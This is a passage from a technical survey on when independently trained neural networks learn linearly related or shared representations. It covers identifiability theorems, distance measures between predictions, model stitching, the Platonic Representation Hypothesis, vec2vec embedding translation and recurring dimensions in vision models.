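f(x) = A f′(x), where A = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀ

The matrix A contains only answer vectors, so it is the same for every input. It is invertible if L′ is too.

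The *diversity condition* is that some choice of answers makes these matrices invertible. It requires at least M + 1 answers whose vectors differ in M independent directions. The smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions and about 50,000 tokens, so it has more than enough answers. ResNet50 has 2,048 neurons in its last hidden layer but only 1,000 ImageNet classes, so it cannot meet the condition.

The proof also uses the probabilities of wrong answers, which accuracy does not measure. If one model assigns three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another assigns them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, both choose the first answer. But the score difference between the second and third answers is 1.1 in the first model and −1.1 in the second, so the equations above do not hold.

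### What a linear map preserves

For example, a model could have two-dimensional embeddings, three inputs P, Q and R, and three answers a, b and c with vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Multiplying every f(x) by the matrix B = [[1, 2], [0, 1]] and every g(y) by B's inverse transpose, [[1, 0], [−2, 1]], gives a second model with answer vectors (0, 0), (1, −2) and (0, 1).

| Input | Embedding in the first model | Embedding in the second model | Probabilities of a, b and c in both |
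|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 |
| Q | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | 0.21, 0.21, 0.58 |
| R | (1, 1) | (3, 1) | 0.16, 0.42, 0.42 |

The predictions agree because the two matrices cancel in every dot product, as the scalings do in matrix factorisation. Linear readouts of one model's embedding also have equivalents in the other. For example, the first coordinate of the first model is 1 for P and R and 0 for Q, and in the second model, the first coordinate minus twice the second gives the same values.

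Single coordinates, angles and distances do not carry over from the first model to the second. In the second model, the first coordinate is 1, 2 and 3 for the three inputs. The cosine between P and Q rises from 0 to 0.89, and P's nearest neighbour changes from R to Q.

Parallel lines stay parallel, however, so if the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model, it is parallel in the other too. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) gives this example in its study of what happens without the diversity condition.

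Without that condition, embeddings can have coordinates that don't affect their dot products with any answer vector, like the spare XOR neurons with outgoing weights of zero, so the complete embeddings of two models with equal predictions may not be linearly related. Marconato and colleagues prove that equal predictions still fix the parts of the embeddings that affect the dot products, up to an invertible linear map, even if the models have different numbers of dimensions.

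Under suitable conditions, certain linear properties provably hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. For example, one can append the question "Is the text written in English?" to many texts and check whether a linear boundary separates the embeddings that lead to "yes" from those that lead to "no". These properties depend only on the parts of the embeddings that affect predictions, so other coordinates cannot change the result.

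### How close trained models come

Separately trained models never have exactly equal predictions, so Roeder and colleagues measured how close to linear the relation between their embeddings is in practice. They used the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map turns one embedding exactly into the other and 0 when the two have no linear relation. In a simulated task with 18 classes and two-dimensional embeddings, which met all the conditions of the theorem, the correlation between two networks' embeddings rose close to its maximum during training. In networks that learned to match the top and bottom patches of CIFAR-10 images, it rose with more training, more data and more hidden neurons, from 64 to 8,192.

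In a comparison of four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, the models' last hidden layers were much more alike than three of their earlier layers. This pattern is expected because the theorem applies only to the last layer, although the four models have different numbers of dimensions and make unequal predictions. No comparable theorem exists for the earlier layers, where interpretability researchers do much of their work.

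### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

It seems natural that nearly equal predictions should imply nearly linear relations between embeddings. Whether they do depends on how one measures "nearly". The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

KL = Σ p(y | x) log [p(y | x)/p′(y | x)]

averaged over inputs. It is zero only when the distributions are equal, and minimising the standard training loss also minimises the KL divergence from the data's distribution. But it multiplies each answer's log-ratio by that answer's probability, so very unlikely answers hardly count.

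Suppose two models both give "cat" a probability of 0.999. One gives "dog" 0.000999 and "spaceship" 0.000001, and the other swaps these two values. The KL divergence between their predictions is only 0.007, but the score of "dog" minus that of "spaceship" is 6.9 in one model and −6.9 in the other. The linear relation between the models' embeddings depends on such differences.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues proved this weakness in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*. In one model, the answer vectors are arranged around a circle, and each input's embedding points closer to its correct answer than to any other. In a second model, some answers trade places on the circle, and the embeddings of their inputs move with them. An invertible linear map can change the gaps between directions in a plane, but it must keep their order around the circle or reverse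 it, so it cannot undo most such rearrangements.

If all the answer vectors then grow longer, both models become almost certain of the correct answer and the KL divergence approaches zero, but the embeddings don't change. In a simulation, increasing the vectors' length from 3 to 18 reduced the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. So when each input has one correct label, two models can both have a nearly perfect training loss and still have embeddings that are far from linearly related.

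Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in ordinary training, using image classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10. In one network, the cluster of trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in another it lay between automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is not small compared with the loss of 2.3 from guessing evenly among ten classes. The experiment shows that equally good models can have dissimilar embeddings, but not that models with nearly equal predictions do in practice. Two dimensions are also very few for ten classes, which nearly forces the clusters to line up around a circle.

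### Distances that count unlikely answers

To get a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues defined the *log-likelihood variance distance*, which gives unlikely answers the same weight as likely ones. For each answer y, let s(y) be the standard deviation across inputs of log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x), and let s′(y) be the same quantity for the second model. The main part of the distance is the standard deviation across inputs of

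log p(y | x)/s(y) − log p′(y | x)/s′(y)

for whichever answer makes it largest. A similar term puts log p(y₀ | x) and log p′(y₀ | x) in the numerators, and others exchange the roles of inputs and answers. Two more terms, with a tiny weight in the experiments, compare the scales themselves. The distance is the largest of all these terms.

If this distance is at most ε, a dissimilarity score for the two models' representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The score is zero for equivalent representations. The bound is informative only when it is below 1, so ε must be under 0.25 for two dimensions and under about 0.00065 for 768. The two CIFAR-10 networks were 1.55 apart, much too far for the bound to be informative.

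Nielsen and colleagues trained 20 networks at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 neurons per layer, to classify points in a plane, and kept those with more than 90% accuracy. As width increased, the distance between the networks' predictions and the dissimilarity of their representations both fell on average and varied less. This agrees with Roeder and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't explain why wide networks make more similar predictions for unlikely answers.

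A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), uses a simpler measure called the *logit distance*. To compute it, one shifts each model's scores to average zero for every input, adds up the squared differences between the two models' scores, averages over inputs and takes the square root. A small logit distance again guarantees a nearly linear relation between the two models' embeddings, provided the scores vary enough in every dimension of the embedding.

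The KL divergence can bound the logit distance too, if no answer's probability ever falls below some value τ:

(logit distance)² ≤ 4(log τ)²/τ × KL

For a language model with a 50,000-token vocabulary, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. The KL divergence would have to be extremely small for the bound to be useful.

Nielsen and colleagues tested the practical consequences with *distillation*, in which a student network learns to reproduce a teacher's predictions. The teachers had learned 33 classes of bird and 33 visual attributes, such as crest colour, from artificial images. The table gives averages over five teachers with five students of each kind.

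| Network | Accuracy on bird classes | Accuracy of linear readouts for attributes | Mean canonical correlation with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute score differences | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared score differences | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The KL students named the birds slightly better than their teachers, but linear readouts for the attributes did little better than chance (0.03). Linear decodability survives when predictions are exactly equal, but matching the teachers' accuracy preserved little of it here. The comparison does not isolate the effect of a small KL divergence, because the students trained on scores also ended up closer to the teacher in KL divergence than the KL students did. Part of their advantage may be that their loss was easier to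 minimise. When the teacher's scores for unlikely answers are mostly noise, a student trained to match every score also learns the noise. Nielsen and colleagues have not yet tried the method on language models.

### Recovering the factors that generated the data

These results relate two learned embeddings to each other without showing that either one reflects anything in the world. However, *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need to Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) proved that an ordinary classifier can recover the hidden factors behind its data up to a linear transformation, if the data arise in a particular way.

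They assume that all classes are equally common, and that each class c has a vector v_c of length 1, with the class vectors differing in enough directions. Every input has a vector z of hidden factors, also of length 1, which might describe an object's size and position. These vectors cluster around the vector of their class, with a probability density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), where κ sets how tight the clusters are. A continuous process then turns z into the input x, and different z always produce different x.

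By Bayes' rule, the correct probability of class c for an input with factors z is

p(c | z) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ exp(κ v_c′·z)

This is the same softmax formula as before, with z as the embedding and κv_c as the answer vector. A classifier with the lowest possible loss has to match these probabilities, so the data source can replace the second model in the earlier proof, and the classifier's embedding must be a linear function of z. The classifier can recover size and position even if the class labels don't include them.

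In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, a linear readout explained 99.8% of the variance in the true factors. The explained variance fell to 82% with 20 factors, and to 66% with five factors in much tighter clusters, so recovery can be incomplete even when the assumptions hold. When the distribution had a different shape from the one assumed, the readout explained 85% in one case and 99.6% in another, so some violations have little effect on recovery.

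Reizinger and colleagues also trained networks to classify objects in standard sets of images with known factors. In one set, the correlation between an object's true size and a linear readout's estimate was 0.99, compared with 0.21 when the readout used raw pixels. On ordinary photographs, readouts did better than chance on most of the properties that people had annotated. This is weaker evidence for the theorem, because the annotated properties are probably not the factors that generated the photographs, and some of them, such as brightness, could be read even from untrained networks.

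### Does the result apply to text?

Language models have plenty of possible answers, but text probably violates several of the other assumptions. The most serious violation may be of the assumption that different factors never produce the same input. "That went well" can be sincere or sarcastic, and no model can recover the speaker's intention from those words alone. Many hidden properties of text, such as its topic or language, are categories rather than points on a continuous sphere. The contexts that come before a common word like "the" are so varied that they are unlikely to form a single cluster. Words also differ greatly in frequency, but this is probably the least serious problem, because a separate constant for each answer could account for it.

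Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, replace these assumptions with ones meant for language. Their hidden concepts are discrete, and different combinations of concepts may produce the same text. They conclude that a language model's last-layer representation is approximately

f(x) ≈ A [log p(c | x)] + b

Here the square brackets contain the log probability, given the text, of each possible combination of concepts c. The representation therefore reflects how likely each combination is, rather than the concepts themselves. This approach suits ambiguous sentences better.

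The approximation requires the text and the next token together to nearly determine the concepts, so the theorem does not cover strongly ambiguous text. Each token used for the diversity condition must also provide little information about which concepts are present. The matrix A generally has no inverse because concepts can combine in far more ways than a representation has dimensions. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, while a representation has at most some thousands of dimensions. The formula alone therefore does not guarantee that a linear readout can recover any particular concept. For individual concepts, Liu and colleagues also assume that the input text alone nearly determines them.

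## Large models trained independently: which structure recurs

The theorem in the previous section covers models whose predictions agree completely. Large models trained by different groups, on different data and for different purposes, are far from meeting that condition, and the earlier sections give many reasons to expect their representations to differ. Yet several kinds of evidence show that these representations have more in common than chance would produce. This is the best argument against treating learned representations as arbitrary, though researchers disagree about what the models share.

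### Joining half of one network to half of another

*Model stitching*, which Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced in 2015, means feeding one network's activations into the later layers of another, usually through a small trained connecting layer. The resulting rise in error is the *stitching penalty*.

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, used this method to compare two possibilities. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every good network has its own kind of representation. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all good networks have roughly the same one. Their results favoured the second scenario. Image classifiers trained with different seeds could be stitched together at any layer with a loss of at most about 3 percentage points of accuracy. Networks trained with and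 without labels could also be stitched together, with losses of up to about 5 points. Stitching early layers trained on 25,000 images into a network trained on 10,000 even improved its accuracy. Stitching in an untrained network caused a large loss, especially at later layers, so the connecting layer was not learning the task by itself.

Bansal and colleagues stitched only corresponding layers. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, tried every pair of layers in 16 small image classifiers and found that a late layer of one network could feed almost any earlier layer of another with high accuracy. They had expected each layer to fit only one or two counterparts. They suspected that the connecting layer was producing unusual activations that happened to make the receiving network give the right answers, but their test of this was inconclusive.

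The two XOR networks from the first section show how this can happen. The answer can be computed from the counting network's activations as h₁ − 2h₂, and the difference network adds its two hidden activations to get its output. A connecting layer can therefore send the difference network (50, −49) when the answer is 1 and (0, 0) when it is 0. The stitched network gets all four inputs right, but its activations are unlike those the difference network normally produces. Those are never negative, and they differ between the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which the connecting layer maps to the same activations.

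Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found that this happens in practice. When a network is stitched to itself, each layer should be most similar to itself. With connecting layers trained on the task, this held for only 64% of layers in one kind of network and 24% in another. They also trained detectors to recognise activations a layer wouldn't normally produce, and these picked out most of the stitched activations, often almost perfectly.

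Their remedy, *direct matching*, fits the connecting layer to reproduce the receiving network's normal activations. With this method, every layer was most similar to itself, and where the stitched network performed well, its activations looked normal. When a connecting layer is trained on the task instead, success shows only that one network contains information the other can use after a simple transformation. Failure is more informative, because the two networks could not be connected even under this permissive test.

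### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and under the hypothesis, models of both are recovering the world that produced them.

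Like the stability score for word embeddings, their main measure, *mutual nearest neighbours*, is the average share of an input's k nearest neighbours that two representations have in common. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave the vision model photographs from Wikipedia and the language model the captions. The score is higher if, for example, a lighthouse photograph has certain harbour photographs among its nearest neighbours and the lighthouse caption has the captions of those same photographs among its own.

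Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a varied set of tasks had more similar representations than those that did badly. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. The highest agreement between language and vision models was only 0.16. This is far above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance with ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs, but more than eight of every ten neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference.

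They suggest three reasons for convergence:

- Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so broad training leaves less choice.
- Larger models are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one.
- Networks favour simple solutions, and larger networks may do so more strongly.

Robustness to weight noise, which singles out one similarity matrix in linear networks, is another possible cause.

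Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical example of what models might converge on. Some models learn to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. In an idealised world, the best such model satisfies

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the chance that a and b occur together. If lighthouses and boats occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their dot product is log 4, or about 1.39, plus the constant. The result is the same whether the model learns from photographs or from text, because both record the same events. This would fix the embedding up to rotation, which is stricter than the linear maps allowed by the theorem on identifiability.

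The argument requires every observation to capture its event completely, but no photograph or caption does. A photograph can't convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a caption omits most of what a photograph shows. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions did increase the agreement between language and vision models. Huh and colleagues also accept that models may resemble one another partly because researchers have similar goals and hardware, and that systems built for one narrow purpose may not converge.

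### How much similarity chance produces

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger models can look more alike for two reasons unrelated to what they have learned.

Greater *width*, meaning more neurons in a layer, can inflate CKA. With only two inputs, CKA is always 1, because centring places the two points on opposite sides of zero, and every such pair has the same similarity matrix apart from its scale. More inputs reduce the inflation but don't remove it. If two networks' activations are independent random numbers, with d neurons each and n inputs, their CKA is about d/(n + d). For 1,024 inputs, that is 0.43 with 768 neurons and 0.80 with 4,096. The inflation is smaller in real networks, whose neurons are correlated, but it still grows with width. The chance level of the neighbour measure is k/(n − 1) at any width.

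Depth can also raise the reported similarity, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Suppose each pair of unrelated layers has a 5% chance of scoring above some level, independently of the other pairs. Two networks with two layers each have four pairs, so the chance that at least one exceeds that level is 19%. With twelve layers each, there are 144 pairs, and the chance is over 99.9%.

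The correction estimates how high the score would be if the models had nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues shuffle which caption belongs to which photograph, repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best pair of layers, and record the highest score. After many shuffles, they take a threshold τ that only 5% of these scores exceed. The corrected score is

(observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

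or zero if the observed score is below τ. If the observed CKA is 0.60 and τ is 0.50, the corrected score is 0.20.

They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall geometry, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for mutual nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. The trend in global geometry therefore became much weaker but did not disappear. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also concludes that the link between performance and similarity is limited to the neighbour measure.

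A version of CKA that is sensitive mainly to short distances showed no agreement after correction. The models increasingly place the same inputs near each other, but not at similar distances. Gröger and colleagues call this the *Aristotelian* Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student, who wrote about relations between things. It is weaker than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since two models with the same overall geometry must also have the same neighbours.

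### Shared relations or shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) pointed out that the two measures in this comparison differ in two ways. The neighbour measure is local and considers only which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain the contrast between them.

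To separate the two, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the points, and counted the links shared by the trees of two representations. Suppose three representations each place four inputs on a line.

| Positions of A, B, C and D | Nearest neighbours | Links in the tree |
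|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 11, 12 | A with B, C with D | A–B, B–C, C–D |
| 0, 1, 101, 102 | A with B, C with D | A–B, B–C, C–D |
| 1, 0, 11, 12 | A with B, C with D | A–B, A–C, C–D |

The first two representations have the same neighbours and the same tree, although the gap between the pairs is ten times as wide in the second. The third has the same neighbours as the others but shares only two of the tree's three links, because a different input connects the two pairs.

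On the same 204 pairs of models, agreement between trees was above chance for every pair and generally rose with the models' size, even after the correction for width and depth. You and colleagues conclude that shared relations extend beyond local neighbourhoods. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the tree is partly a local measure. It always links each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This probably helps explain the rank correlation of 0.97 between tree scores and neighbour scores.

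They then added distances to both measures. Each shared link counts in full only if its length, after rescaling, is the same in both representations. A parameter τ, unrelated to the threshold τ above, controls how quickly the credit falls as the lengths diverge. A link that is 10% longer in one model keeps 91% of its credit at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and almost none at τ = 0.01. At these settings, average agreement fell to about 84%, 37% and 6% of its original level, and the proportional drop was almost the same for neighbours and trees.

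A stricter test always gives lower scores, but agreement also rose less with model size as the test became stricter, both locally and globally. The main division is therefore between relations and distances, rather than between local and global structure. Local and global agreement differed clearly only under very strict settings, such as τ = 0.0001, where about 90% of model pairs still agreed more than chance on neighbours, compared with 40% on trees.

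### Translating embeddings without a dictionary

These tests compare image models with text models. Models trained on the same kind of input seem to share more structure. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, which converts one text model's embeddings into another's without needing embeddings of the same text from both.

Embeddings from two models can be matched without knowing which texts the second model encoded, if the two sets have similar and sufficiently irregular shapes. Suppose three texts form a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 in one model, and three vectors from unknown texts form a triangle with the same sides in the other. Only one way of matching them preserves the distances. If both triangles were equilateral, all six ways would preserve them equally well.

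Vec2vec passes each model's vectors through a shared space. Its training has four aims:

- A second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones.
- A vector sent into the shared space and back should return unchanged.
- So should a vector translated into the other model's space and back.
- The dot products between texts should survive translation.

Jha and colleagues trained the translator on a million passages per model, with no passage in both sets. To test a translated vector, they checked whether it was closer to the target model's own vector for the same text than to its vectors for thousands of other texts. Unlike stitching on a task, this test requires the translator to reproduce the target representation itself.

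The table gives results for translating from the Granite model to the GTE model. The comparison method had an advantage because it was given the correct target vectors in shuffled order.

| Method | Texts | Average cosine with the true vector | True vector ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison method | questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.85 | 0% |
| vec2vec | questions and Wikipedia answers | 0.87 | 95% |
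| vec2vec | tweets | 0.85 | 95% |
| vec2vec | medical records | 0.85 | 8% |

The rankings are much better evidence here than the cosine, which is almost as high when the match is wrong. Three of the five main models share the BERT architecture, and their vectors were already close enough to match at least 99% of texts without translation. In the 14 translations between models with different architectures, vec2vec ranked the true vector first for 82% to 100% of texts like those it had trained on.

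This is strong evidence that independently trained text models represent ordinary text with related geometry. The poor result on medical records may mean that the models differ more on such text, or that the translator had learned too little about it. The translator's training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several runs. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), aligns the embeddings with linear transformations.

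The results are compatible with the 2026 findings about distances, because vec2vec is a nonlinear network that can stretch one space to fit another, and it translates only between text models, not between text and images. Vec2vec also creates a security risk, since someone who steals a database of embeddings from an unknown model can translate them into the space of a familiar model and infer, for example, what an email was about.

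### Numbers: the same spikes with different uses

Close agreement between two models doesn't show what they represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises this objection to the Platonic hypothesis using the *disjunction problem* from philosophy. If part of a model responds to horses and also to cows seen at dusk, it might represent horses and respond to the cows by mistake, or it might represent "horse or cow at dusk". Measuring correlations can't show which it represents, even if every model responds in the same way.

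The same pattern in language models' representations of numbers can have quite different origins. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999 in models including transformers, recurrent networks and classical word vectors. They used Fourier analysis, which measures how strongly the embeddings vary with each period. Every model had spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10, like the waves in Llama that an earlier section described.

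A spike at period 10 suggests that a model has encoded the last digit. Fu and colleagues checked this by training linear readouts to recover the digit. The table uses Cohen's kappa to compare several models trained on the same 10 billion tokens. A kappa of 0 again means chance.

| Source of the number representation | Spikes at 2, 5 and 10 | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | yes | 0.85 |
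| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent network | yes | 0.78 |
| word2vec | yes | 0.29 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent network | yes | about 0 |
| How often each number occurs in the text | yes | about 0 |

The last row involves no learned model. The frequencies of numbers in text have the same spikes, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

Fu and colleagues prove that a spike is necessary for such a readout but not sufficient. Suppose a model represents each number from 0 to 9 by a single value, 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd numbers, plus B times the number of complete pairs before it. With B = 0.1, the even numbers lie between 0 and 0.4 and the odd numbers between 1 and 1.4, so a threshold separates them perfectly. With B = 1, the even numbers lie at 0 to 4 and the odd numbers at 1 to 5, and the best threshold classifies only six of the ten correctly. The average difference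 between odd and even numbers is 1 in both cases, so the spike at period 2 is equally high. The LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's, but variation among numbers with the same last digit kept the readout from using it.

Changing the training text showed where the readable structure comes from. When the researchers replaced every number with a random one drawn from the overall frequencies, the spikes remained but the readout fell to chance. When they swapped the numbers between texts but kept their sequences intact, kappa fell from 0.85 to 0.29. When they allowed only one number in each training sequence, kappa was 0.45. The model therefore learns from both the surrounding words and the other numbers. Architecture also matters, since adding connections that skip layers allowed the LSTM to learn the structure.

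When models were trained only on addition, whether the same structure recurred depended on the length of the numbers. With numbers of up to nine digits, which the models read in blocks of three, two optimisers produced the same spikes and nearly perfect readouts. When each number fitted into a single token, the representations varied with the optimiser and the seed, and models trained with one of the optimisers generalised with one seed but not the other. Only the longer problems require the model to compute each block's sum modulo 1,000, which favours periods that divide 1,000.

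The periods also depended on how the numbers were written. Training on addition in base 15 produced readable structure for remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead. In models trained on ordinary text, readouts for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 stayed near chance. The structure that recurs across language models therefore comes partly from decimal notation and how tokenizers divide numbers, not from arithmetic itself, so a shared representation can reflect a convention in the data rather than a shared model of reality.

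### The dimensions that vision models share

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked which parts of a representation recur across 162 vision models. For each model, they computed a matrix of similarities between 22,248 photographs of objects and approximated it as WWᵀ, where W has 50 columns and no negative entries. Each column is a dimension, and its entries show how strongly each photograph belongs to it. One dimension might have high values for animals and another for red things.

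A dimension's score is its average agreement with its matched dimension in each of the other models. A score of 0 is the level expected by chance, and 1 is perfect recurrence. The highest of the 8,100 scores was 0.54. Repeated analyses of the same model typically agree at about 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions recur only partly.

People then looked at the photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 of the dimensions. They found no common theme in 78% of the dimensions that recurred least and in 4% of those that recurred most. Most of the recurring dimensions grouped objects by meaning, such as food or animals. Models with more recurring dimensions also better predicted neural activity in macaques and which of three objects people would choose as the odd one out.

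Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found no sign that better models are easier to interpret. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from six vision transformers and showed 377 participants examples of what activated each feature. In one task, participants clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new image. In another, they described the feature in words. Four widely used general-purpose models scored lower on both tasks than an ordinary classifier of the same size. On the clicking task, where chance is 50 and the maximum is 100, the classifier scored 86 and the four general-purpose models scored 71 to 80.

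A model's performance at classifying or segmenting images did not significantly predict how interpretable its features were. With only six models, a correlation has to be above about 0.8 to count as significant, so a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible. The correlations with classification and segmentation were all negative, so more capable models are unlikely to be much easier to interpret.

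Both findings can hold because Mahner and colleagues relate interpretability to recurrence across individual dimensions, while Colin and colleagues relate it to performance across whole models. They would conflict only if more accurate models had more recurring dimensions, but Mahner and colleagues found almost no correlation between average recurrence and ImageNet accuracy across 101 models (−0.04). For example, a model with 80% accuracy might have 30 recurring dimensions out of 50, and a model with 85% accuracy only 20. If people can interpret mainly the recurring dimensions, the less accurate model would be easier to interpret.

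Resemblance to human judgment may connect the two results. Colin and colleagues found that models whose broad similarities matched people's had more interpretable features, and Mahner and colleagues found that such models had more recurring dimensions. Mahner and colleagues also examined nine models that had been trained further on human similarity judgments, and recurrence had increased in eight of them. But the two studies extracted features by different methods, and neither tested whether the features participants understood in Colin's study were the ones that recurred in Mahner's.

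The lack of a link with accuracy also seems to conflict with the finding by Huh and colleagues that better vision models are more alike. But Huh and colleagues compared neighbours and judged models on many tasks, while Mahner and colleagues averaged over separate dimensions and judged models by accuracy on one task. Breadth of training does seem to matter. In networks trained on single visual tasks, average recurrence ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 across groups of tasks, compared with a median of 0.22 for all 162 models. Among these single-task networks, it was highest for recognising objects and lowest for removing noise from images.

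Dimensions that recur across models are not necessarily the most important ones in a model. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much less accurately the remaining ones reproduced the model's similarity matrix. This drop was almost uncorrelated with how widely the dimension recurred (correlation of 0.01). A researcher who studies only the shared, interpretable dimensions would therefore miss much of each model's geometry, though not necessarily much of what determines its answers.
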